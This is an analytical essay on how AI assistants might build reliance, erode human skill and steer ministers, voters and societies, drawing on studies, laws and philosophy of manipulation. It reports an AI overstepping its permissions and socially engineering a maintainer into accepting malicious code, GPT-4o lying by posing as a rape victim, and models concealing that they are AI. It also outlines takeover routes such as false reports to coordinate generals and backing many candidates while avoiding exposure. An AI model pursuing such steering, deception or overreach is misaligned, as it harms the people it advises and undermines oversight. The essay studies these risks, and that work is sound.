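The result is sensitive to the example's assumption that no reliance fades. If 5 percent faded each round, the threshold would rise to 0.952, and an adviser with a patience of 0.95 would do best to simply answer. If 10 percent or more faded, no amount of patience would make building reliance worthwhile. No experiment has measured δ over years of use. Data on how opinions fade after a single conversation are not a good substitute, because a minister can forget an argument and keep the habit of asking for advice.

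Trials lasting a few weeks give mixed support for steady growth in reliance. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people were assigned to discuss personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none, for three weeks. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one narrowed the gap between people's willingness to seek advice from an AI and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The change appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a jump than gradual growth. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people take subjective personal questions to AI, found that such use rose over three weeks with a flattering model, but the trend did not differ significantly from those with balanced or challenging models. Reliance may therefore grow through ordinary use, as in the five-day trial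 by Akbulut and colleagues, even if the AI does nothing special to encourage it.

Oberman also assumes that reliance does not depend on whether the advice is good. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since people can learn from an adviser's mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-correct AI 67 percent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 percent of the time. When they did not see the answers, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so they had not learned which AI to trust.

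Even feedback did not fully protect people. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of participants on a question they were unsure about. Participants who noticed that it was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. People tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start and to rely on it less only after seeing evidence of errors, so an ε of 0 at launch may be unrealistic for a well-known assistant.

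People can learn more with longer practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants became substantially better at interpreting an AI's confidence over 50 trials with feedback. But *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises research on robots which found that trust can grow over several sessions even if the error rate stays the same, and that it falls most sharply after the first failure. With the data centre, the first visible failure might take years to appear.

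A single ε also doesn't capture differences in how people use advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes a general readiness to accept advice from the ability to tell whether it is good. Suppose half of an assistant's advice is good. One minister accepts half of the good advice and half of the bad, while another accepts 90 percent of the good and 10 percent of the bad. Both have an ε of 0.5, but the first accepts bad advice five times as often. The model also leaves out people who use what they learn from advice to make a different plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another way around it.

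Compliance also varies with what is at stake. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped people from admitting that they didn't know an answer. Paying them for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and overrule it more often. An AI's influence over routine spending may therefore be a poor predictor of its influence over a treaty. ε is also hard to measure, even in a simple task. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people revised forecasts after seeing a recommendation from a personal AI. By one method they gave the advice a weight of 0.55, and by another they moved 41 percent of the way towards it.

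The weakest assumption may be that approval rises with reliance. If α were 0, the adviser would never gain by building reliance. Kirk and colleagues compared AI that tried to form a relationship with AI that kept its distance. The friendlier AI was 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session, while people's sadness at ending the conversations grew. An adviser might therefore gain little from people's attachment if it is scored on how much they enjoy each conversation, but it could gain more if it is scored on whether they come back.

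People can also rate an adviser more highly without being more influenced by it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who had talked to an AI rated their adviser as much more trustworthy and convincing than those who had talked to another participant. But they said they would give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

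When the AI suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. The users seem to have influenced the AI's advice more than the AI influenced their donations. The AI was not instructed to change anyone's donation, and each person had only one conversation, so this is weak evidence about an assistant that has a target and years to reach it. The study does show that high ratings do not measure ε.

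Finally, people's wants stay fixed in the model, but an AI may change them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with the friendlier AI raised people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the more distant AI. If an assistant gradually made the minister prefer the easy task, even decisions made without its advice would stop serving what the minister originally wanted. The loss, judged by those original wants, would be larger than we would estimate from ε.

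### Losing the skill to decide alone

Ignoring the assistant protects the minister only if the minister can still do the work. Oberman's model assumes this ability stays constant, although he notes that it would really decline with disuse. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies of people using AI over time measure whether they rely on it appropriately, not whether they keep their own judgement.

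The best experimental evidence covers only ten or fifteen minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then took it away without warning for the last three. In the better controlled of two such experiments, people who had used the AI solved 71 percent of the last problems, while those who had worked alone solved 77 percent. The drop was mostly among people who had used the AI to get answers, who solved 65 percent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the drop probably reflects missed practice and lower motivation more than a lasting loss of skill.

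Evidence collected from doctors over months is conflicting. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study had no control group, so changes in the patients could explain some of the fall.

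*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI, over 5,013 examinations. After they stopped using it, experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 27.2 percent of examinations, compared with 28.3 percent before they started. The difference could be due to chance. The margin of error makes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, but a smaller fall is still plausible. In both studies the doctors kept practising, because they continued to look for growths while the AI marked suspicious spots. A minister who signs whatever the assistant drafts gets much less practice.

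Reliance and loss of skill can reinforce each other even if the adviser has no reason to encourage either. Some of the software engineering students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) had stopped checking what the AI produced and turned to it even more when they got stuck. Huang and Vishnoi model this kind of loop in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026). In their model, people delegate more when the AI does better work than they do, and their skill improves with practice and decays with delegation. The two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation.

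Suppose a person and an AI start out equally skilled, with skill *a* on a scale from 0 to 1. At the decay rate Huang and Vishnoi use in their main examples, the person ends up in the low-skill outcome if they begin by delegating more than (1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*) of their tasks. That threshold is a third for a skill of 0.5 and 11 percent for a skill of 0.8. Better AI also makes the low-skill outcome more likely for people of any given skill. These results come from a simplified model that nobody has fitted to real people, so the direction of the effects is more informative than the exact numbers.

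*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) gives another reason why better AI can be worse for workers' skills. In the paper's model, an AI works with probability π, and workers practise alone only when it fails. In one period, they can narrow the gap between their skill and the AI's by at most an amount proportional to π(1 − π). This is 0.25 for an AI that works half the time, but about 0.01 for one that works 99 percent of the time. Workers therefore get the least practice when the AI is most reliable, which is also when a failure would surprise them most.

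Caps and resets do not restore lost skill. If a cap holds ε at 0.2 but the minister's own decisions become only half as good, the minister's guarantee falls from 0.8 per round to 0.4. Making the minister decide many cases alone, as in the ministry's cap, would at least give the minister practice as well as limit the assistant's influence. But decisions would be worse whenever the assistant would have been right, and this loss grows as the assistant improves.

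## From steering individuals to ruling a society

A minister who can no longer decide anything without an AI assistant is a problem for one ministry. Other people can still refuse funding, reverse the decision or vote the government out. To rule a society, an AI would need enough influence to overcome their opposition too. It might win over the few people who make the biggest decisions, or persuade the public. People might also hand over one task after another until their own choices stopped mattering, even if no AI was aiming for that result.

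### Influencing the few people who decide

An AI has the fewest people to influence if it targets key decision-makers. If a cabinet of nine is split five to four, changing the vote of one minister in the majority reverses the result. The AI has to gain access to that minister, earn their trust by being useful, and influence the decision before anybody can block it. The influence has to last only until the decision is hard to reverse, which could be a few weeks for a contract or several years for a constitutional change.

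*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that the AI could also reach a leader, such as the minister, through close allies, constituents and social media, and that the leader might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried.

How persuasive the AI must be depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose it has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each of three officials. If any one of them can approve the data centre, the chance of approval is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If all three must approve it, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Requiring several signatures is a strong defence only if the officials judge independently. If all three rely on the same assistant, and its argument convinces either all of them or none, the chance of getting three signatures rises to 20 percent.

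An AI could sometimes steer a group by changing what its members expect of each other, without changing what any of them wants. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, counts this as a form of persuasion and gives the example of convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose there are five generals, and each will join only if the other four do. They will all join if they all expect the coup to succeed, and none will if they all expect it to fail. An adviser trusted by all five could move them from one outcome to the other with a false report that then comes true, like the election forecasts that voters fulfilled by reacting to them. The generals could prevent this by talking to each other without the adviser.

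Honest persuasion might also be enough. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. A persuader who is good at finding mutually beneficial actions can achieve a lot without deceiving anyone. For example, an AI assistant might notice that a governor wants jobs, the treasury wants to sell an empty site and the transport minister wants a reason to build a railway line. A data centre on that site would satisfy all three. Binder thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could probably become far more persuasive than humans by this method alone.

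However, an AI that persuades honestly can only get people to do what benefits them, so it could not talk a cabinet into giving up power for nothing. A series of honest bargains among officials could still be bad for the public, because the bargains may harm people who have no part in them, such as households whose electricity bills rise when a data centre is built.

Kastner's fictional scenario about an AI called Agent-5 describes a longer version of this route. The chief executive of an AI company takes credit for Agent-5's apparent benefits, some of them illusory, and gradually rises to political power. Kastner replaced the military coup in an earlier draft because an AI that could use robots to defeat an army could probably take power less forcefully. Agent-5 is better at politics than any human, but Kastner tentatively thinks an AI only as skilled as the best human politicians might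 succeed if it also knew in detail what everybody involved wanted and knew. As fiction, the scenario can show that these steps are consistent with each other, but it isn't evidence that they are likely.

In one small case, a model has already tried to influence the person whose approval it needed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the case in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). In the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do. Among other things, it used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. But finding the right person is only the first step, and a software maintainer is much easier to reach than a head of government.

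Governments also have long experience of biased advisers. Generals exaggerate threats, and economists have political views, but neither group usually ends up ruling, partly because ministers hear from several advisers who disagree. This is a good reason to doubt that one clever AI assistant could take over a government, but it is a weaker reason if the minister, the minister's critics and the officials who check the figures all consult the same system.

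### Persuading the public

Winning over the public requires influencing many more people, but each of them less. In an election with 40 million votes, a candidate losing by 51 to 49 percent needs just over 400,000 people, or about 1 percent of voters, to switch sides. The change has to last only until they vote. To stay in power, the winner would have to do this again at every election or use the first victory to weaken later elections.

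*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes a slower process that does not depend on elections. It lists tools that already existed in weak forms, including programs that test which messages work, feeds that filter what people see, chatbots, and "coaches" that would advise a human persuader during a conversation. Political and religious movements would use such tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal. Larger movements would have more money and data to improve their tools, so they would grow further. Kokotajlo expects this to end with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

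The tools would not have to be very good. Kokotajlo suggests that a program that made a movement's ideas spread 10 percent faster would matter a great deal. If two movements start at the same size and one gains 10 percent on the other in each round of recruitment, it will be about 2.6 times as large after ten rounds and 10.8 times as large after 25. The gap can't keep growing forever, since the movement will run out of people to recruit or its rival will copy the tool. Kokotajlo accepts that the balance might not change if both sides had equally good tools, but thinks the tools would be unevenly distributed.

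The movements supply the targets here, so the AI needs no aims of its own. Kokotajlo expected slow progress, improving defences and a moderate decline in people's ability to reason together, not a whole world driven mad by propaganda. He thought this decline would make it harder for people to notice and solve other problems with AI.

Linch is more worried, and thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future. Linch also thinks persuasion would be central to many of the earliest and most probable ways for AI to take over. Linch defines superhuman persuasion as being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not as hypnotising people. But after evidence emerged in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch now considers superhuman persuasion somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated.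 That weakens the case for persuasion as the first step towards a takeover, because an AI that could already do all AI research might have other ways to gain power.

### Losing influence without a plotter

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and others argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to take it. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, buy, create, pay taxes and fight. If AI does more of these things, that need shrinks. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, rather than from taxes on wages, has less reason to worry about a general strike and more reason to worry about those companies.

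Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI saves money, and a ministry that lets AI draft its laws works faster. Those that refuse may fall behind. As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

This scenario requires AI to do most work well and cheaply, and the effects have to reach nearly everyone and last for years or decades. It doesn't require AI to predict or persuade anybody, so it avoids most of the doubts about prediction and steering. But it gives much stronger support to the claim that people could lose power than to the claim that an AI would rule them, because nothing in it aims at any particular decision.

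Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the steps that a permanent loss of human influence would require: people transfer important authority to AI, their real influence declines, they lose any realistic way of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Plenty of delegation is harmless because people keep the right to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions that can change what was delegated.

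Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish levels of control. A minister who lets an AI allocate hospital beds has lost control of the beds, but still controls the hospitals if the ministry can cancel the contract. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether people could take back authority. A right to cancel is of little use if nobody remembers how to allocate beds, so the loss of skill described earlier matters more here than any AI's ability to argue.

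### Why large effects have not appeared

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI persuasion has had effects outside experiments and found almost none. If AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest, such effects should have appeared by now.

In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of it. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, they lost badly, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

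This is weaker evidence than it looks. Polls miss for many reasons, and the last polls would already reflect any earlier change of mind. An advertisement made with AI is also a one-way message, which is quite different from a conversation with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People argued back less when they thought it was an AI, apparently because they did not expect to change its mind, and this made them easier to persuade. The advantage of presenting itself as an AI disappeared when a one-way message replaced the conversation.

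A chatbot could be as persuasive in a campaign as in the laboratory and still make no visible difference, because so few voters reply. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent of those targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would get 17,000 replies and at most 3,400 long conversations. Even if 3 in every 100 people who replied changed their vote, roughly the difference found in the American experiment with opposing chatbots, the campaign would gain about 510 votes.

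Tadepalli also considers foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and those that people don't notice may be working.

#### Attention and access

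Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In an experiment, researchers pay people to read what the chatbot writes. In real life, the chatbot competes for their attention with work, family and everything else on their phones.

This also limits how much money AI can save, because AI makes the conversation almost free but does not make it much cheaper to find someone willing to have it. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. With $10 million, a campaign could therefore persuade 100,000 voters by traditional methods and between about 133,000 and 208,000 with AI. That is a useful advantage, but a rival with twice the money could roughly match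 it without AI.

Powerful people are even harder to reach because their staff decide what gets through, so a stranger's chatbot will probably never talk to a minister.

#### Distrust and rival persuaders

People give little weight to claims from sources they don't know. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that an anonymous account has ever changed anyone's mind on the subject. But in experiments, people tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

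Tomaino's results suggest this could change. When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade it, they argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage. So people who get used to arguing with AI may become harder for it to persuade. But they need to know that they are talking to an AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports an AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI close to 90 percent of the time. A single instruction never to disclose this cut the figure to under 5 percent.

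Competition between persuaders also makes it harder for any one of them to rule. If one party's chatbots win over 3 percent of voters and the other party's win over 2 percent, the first party's net gain is only 1 percent, even though both sides' chatbots are effective. But competition does not guarantee that people learn the truth, because two AIs that argue against each other may both mislead, and neither may be able to detect the other's false claims.

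#### Fading

The effects also wear off. Faisal reports that in AISI's 2025 experiment on British political issues, well over half of the change in people's opinions had gone after a month. This makes it much harder to rule a society by persuading the public, since an AI would have to persuade millions of people again and again. The fading hardly affects the gradual loss of influence, which doesn't require anyone to change their opinion, and Kokotajlo's movements could counter it by repeatedly renewing their members' beliefs.

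In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. The estimate covers building relationships, mass persuasion and founding movements as well as conversation. Linch trusts the lack of visible effects more than the experiments. In the December essay, Linch writes that people in jobs that depend on persuasion seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do, whereas software engineers use them far more. If AI were already better than professionals at most sales work, one would expect sales departments to use it more nearly as much as software companies do.

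### What the missing effects can't rule out

The doubts about getting people's attention apply mainly to messages from strangers. People choose to open an assistant, and the minister reads what it writes every morning. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out some kinds of influence, such as an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. A failed text-message campaign is therefore strong evidence about political chatbots but weak evidence about an assistant people already trust.

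Experiments may also underestimate how well AI can persuade people when it ignores a university's ethics rules, as someone trying to take power probably would. Linch compares two tests based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments by GPT-4o, the model did better than about 78 percent of the human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum, where it seems to have done better than 98 percent of users. It also lied freely, for example by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The two tests measured different things, so the gap between their results is not a reliable estimate of how much lying helps.

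Faisal describes an AISI study of 14,779 British adults in which a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21 to about 40 percent. These participants were also paid volunteers, and signing a petition takes little effort, but the result suggests that AI can change what people do as well as what they say in questionnaires.

A slight advantage may be enough at the right moment. Lenin and Napoleon had only human abilities, but war and revolution helped them take over states. An AI would not have to pick the winner, since it could back many ambitious people and concentrate on those who did well. If each of 20 candidates had an independent 5 percent chance of gaining power, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). But if each attempt also had a 10 percent chance of exposing the whole effort, the chance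 of avoiding exposure in all 20 would be only 12 percent. The argument is much stronger for an AI that can fail without anybody finding out why.

The absence of large effects so far is stronger evidence about present AI systems than about future ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that present AI is already a powerful political persuader. If it is, there is a 90 percent chance we would have seen large effects by now, and if it isn't, there is a 5 percent chance we would mistakenly think we had. Seeing nothing should then lower the 30 percent to about 4 percent. Now suppose the 30 percent is the chance that AI will be that powerful in five years. Even if that is true, we might have only a 20 percent chance of seeing clear signs today, so seeing nothing lowers the 30 percent only to about 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how Tadepalli and Linch can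 agree about the present and still disagree about how much to worry.

This reply becomes weaker if people keep repeating it every year. If assistants become much more capable and widely used, but elections, sales and propaganda still look the same, that will be evidence against the stronger claims too.

### Laws and company thresholds

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Changing people's behaviour can be either the system's aim or just its effect. The article separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic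 situation in harmful ways. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban could cover an assistant that deceived the minister with a padded budget, but a regulator would have to show that the deception changed the decision and was likely to cause significant harm. It would probably not cover Binder's honest bargains, because they involve no deception and leave people well informed. It fits the gradual loss of influence even less well, because a ministry can delegate too much without anyone using a manipulative technique on it.

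The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, addresses risks from the most capable models before anyone has been harmed. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular, including harmful manipulation. The code's description of this risk includes targeting large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so it covers both routes that depend on persuasion. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

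Some companies have also set their own thresholds. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that defines when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Experiments such as those by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues can measure changes in belief, but they can't easily show whether the harm would be severe across a whole society, so the company has to use its own judgement about when a model has reached the threshold.

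OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk to track. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would address the risk through other measures, such as rules for how its models behave, a ban on using them for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

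One argument for this decision is that the revised framework focuses on severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and harm on that scale is hard to trace to a persuasive chatbot. But a rule against political campaigning restrains customers and doesn't address a model that steers people without being instructed to. The decision also means that a model's persuasive ability alone would not trigger the framework's safeguards before release, however well the model did in tests against human experts.

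## Whether steered choices are still free

Predicting a choice does not make it less free. If someone predicts that a friend will order the fish because the friend always does, the prediction does not cause the order, and the friend could still ask for soup. The same is true when the minister's assistant forecasts that the minister will cut a budget by a tenth. The minister's freedom comes into doubt when the assistant uses the forecast to change what the minister does.

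### A watcher who never has to act

Many philosophers once thought it obvious that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that this is false. He imagined a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to make a particular decision. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will do, but would rather not reveal his involvement. If he sees that Jones is about to decide differently, he will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain to change the decision. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

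Although Jones could not have done anything else, Frankfurt argues that he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what happened. Frankfurt replaces the old principle with a weaker one, that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

Black has to predict Jones's decision. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that Jones's face has always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. In another footnote, he says a machine could do Black's job. Suppose the minister's assistant is such a machine and its steering always works. If 90 of the minister's next 100 decisions would match its target anyway, it has to steer only the other ten. By Frankfurt's reasoning, the minister is fully responsible for the 90, although none of them could have gone the other way.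 So a controller that predicts well can have complete control without steering most decisions.

Frankfurt's case is about responsibility and leaves open whether Jones is free. Frankfurt accepts that what Jones does is not up to him, so anyone who thinks freedom means having real alternatives can say that Jones is responsible but not free. The theory of domination addresses the separate question of whether Black wrongs Jones just by having this power.

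Some philosophers doubt that Jones has no alternatives. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" objection that Black needs a warning sign, such as a twitch or a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given one. This would be little comfort to the minister, whose only alternative would be to hesitate and then be steered. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that people who start with the ordinary view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise have no reason to give it up because of such stories.

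### Control that nobody resists

Frankfurt's case has little bearing on the ten decisions that the assistant does steer. The philosopher Robert Kane, quoted in McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (2014), distinguishes two ways of getting people to do what we want. Constraining control forces them to act against their will. Covert nonconstraining control gets them to want what the controller wants, so that they feel they have made up their own minds. Steering that people do not notice is covert control.

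Kane's example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community without coercion or punishment. Its members can do whatever they want, but their upbringing has conditioned them to want only what they can have. They are thoroughly satisfied, and the founder, Frazier, calls the community "the freest place on earth". Kane disagrees because other people created the members' purposes.

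The minister's situation is less extreme than the one in *Walden Two*, which is closer to a society where AI has raised the children. The minister acquired an assistant in middle age and already had values of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes global manipulation, which reprograms all or most of a person's mind, from ordinary manipulation such as guilt trips and exaggeration. It adds that few philosophers have studied how the two are related.

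### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a much broader conclusion. His target is compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In each of his four cases, as McKenna summarises them, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning moment by moment with a device like a radio.
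2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to be selfish much of the time, but cannot control him afterwards.
3. Plum's home and community trained him to be equally selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world and turned out equally selfish.

In every case, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for acting freely. He acts in character, and the desire he acts on is one he approves of and could resist. He would have acted differently if his reasons had been different enough, and he can often control his behaviour for moral reasons.

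Pereboom expects readers to agree that the radio-controlled Plum is not responsible. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility, so the Plum with the normal upbringing is not responsible either. In every case, causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

If this argument is sound, steered people would lack the kind of free will that makes someone deserve praise or blame, but in a deterministic world so would everyone else, so the AI would not have taken it from them. To show that steering in particular makes people unfree, we need a relevant difference between steering and ordinary causes, and Pereboom denies that there is one.

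### Two ways to reply

McKenna replies by taking the cases in the opposite order. The Plum with a normal upbringing has the inner life of any other adult, including guilt, pride and resentment. Someone undecided about determinism should say it is not clear that this Plum lacks responsibility. If the cases do not differ in any way that matters, it is not clear that the radio-controlled Plum lacks it either. McKenna does not claim to have shown that Plum is free.

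Pereboom answers that undecided people should let the clearer case guide them, and that the case of the radio-controlled Plum is clearer. McKenna accepts this case as evidence but weighs it against real lives. His example is Ann, who saw a parent die slowly during the early, brutal years of chemotherapy and came to believe that nobody should waste their life. Ann did not choose the experience that gave her this value, but she regards it as a source of her freedom. Pereboom admits that such examples count against his view. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he also says that his argument is "not rationally coercive", so a compatibilist with different intuitions about the cases is not being irrational.

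Moore criticises replies like McKenna's for relying on how things seem to the manipulated person. This criticism is a serious worry for steering, because being steered can feel just like deciding, as it apparently did for many of the analysts whose AI agent had followed a coin toss.

Other compatibilists accept that the manipulated Plum is not responsible and look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes two main candidates. One is the action's relation to the manipulator, and the other is that manipulation bypasses people's ability to form and assess their own values.

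Both face counterexamples. Suppose an electromagnetic storm turns a gentle woman called Natalie into a killer overnight. If she is not responsible, the reason cannot be her relation to a manipulator, because there is no manipulator. Now suppose a goddess designs an embryo so that the man it becomes will perform a certain action 30 years later. His abilities develop normally and nothing bypasses them, but many people think he is not responsible for it.

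Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that someone under direct manipulation is not acting intentionally, let alone freely. That may be true of a man with a device controlling his brain, but it is less plausible for the minister, who reads the briefing, thinks about it and signs.

A more useful difference for AI is whether the manipulator would adjust to resistance. Pereboom now prefers a version of the first case in which the scientists press a button once, just before Plum starts to think about White. This makes his reasoning 15 units more selfish, which is exactly enough to make him decide to kill her. If he had just had good news, such as a pay rise, he would have needed 16 units to reach that decision, so he would have spared her. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that we judge this Plum differently from an ordinary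 one because we assume the scientists would simply increase the dose. Pereboom replies by stipulating that their equipment cannot produce more than 15 units, and he still thinks Plum is not responsible.

Closed-loop steering adjusts to a person's resistance. If a minister becomes more sceptical, the AI assistant steering them changes its next briefing, whereas a bad upbringing or a bad night's sleep does not get worse to overcome the minister's resistance. Someone who thinks this difference matters can say that the assistant makes the minister unfree without saying that everyone is unfree. This is the most promising reply for people who think AI steering is a special threat, though it does not cover a system that gives everybody the same message and never adjusts.

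Real steering often fails, but that does not by itself make the choices it does steer free. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, object that manipulation arguments assume perfect prediction, which determinism does not make possible. But De Marco and Cyr point out that adding a little chance to the cases hardly changes people's reactions. If Plum had a small chance of fainting before he decided, he would not seem more responsible when he didn't faint. The same reasoning applies to steering that works 70 percent of the time.

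Responsibility may also be a matter of degree. One view that De Marco and Cyr survey is that manipulated people are less to blame than others for the same act. McKenna has suggested instead that people manipulated in adulthood are fully responsible for what they do next but not for the character they act from. On that view, the minister could be fully to blame for signing a bad contract but not for having become too trusting of the assistant.

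### Wanting what one wants

Philosophers of autonomy, or self-government, disagree about whether it matters where a desire comes from. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes Beth, a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor fails to persuade her to spend all her time studying, so he has neuroscientists secretly change what she cares about. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she has planned. She weighs the reasons and cancels the trip to study.

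Frankfurt's own theory implies that Beth acts freely, because he thinks freedom depends on whether people want to have the desire that moves them. An addict who takes a drug while wishing to be rid of the craving is not free in this sense, but Beth has no such conflict. De Marco and Cyr quote Frankfurt as holding that the origin of the conditions that produced a choice does not affect how autonomous it is. Gerald Dworkin also based autonomy on people's ability to reflect on their desires and accept or change them. However, his early work required this reflection to be free of manipulation, so Beth would not count as autonomous if the neuroscientists had changed how she reflects.

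In John Christman's theory, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. Roughly, it is their own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. Beth would presumably have resisted the neuroscientists, so her new desire to study is not her own.

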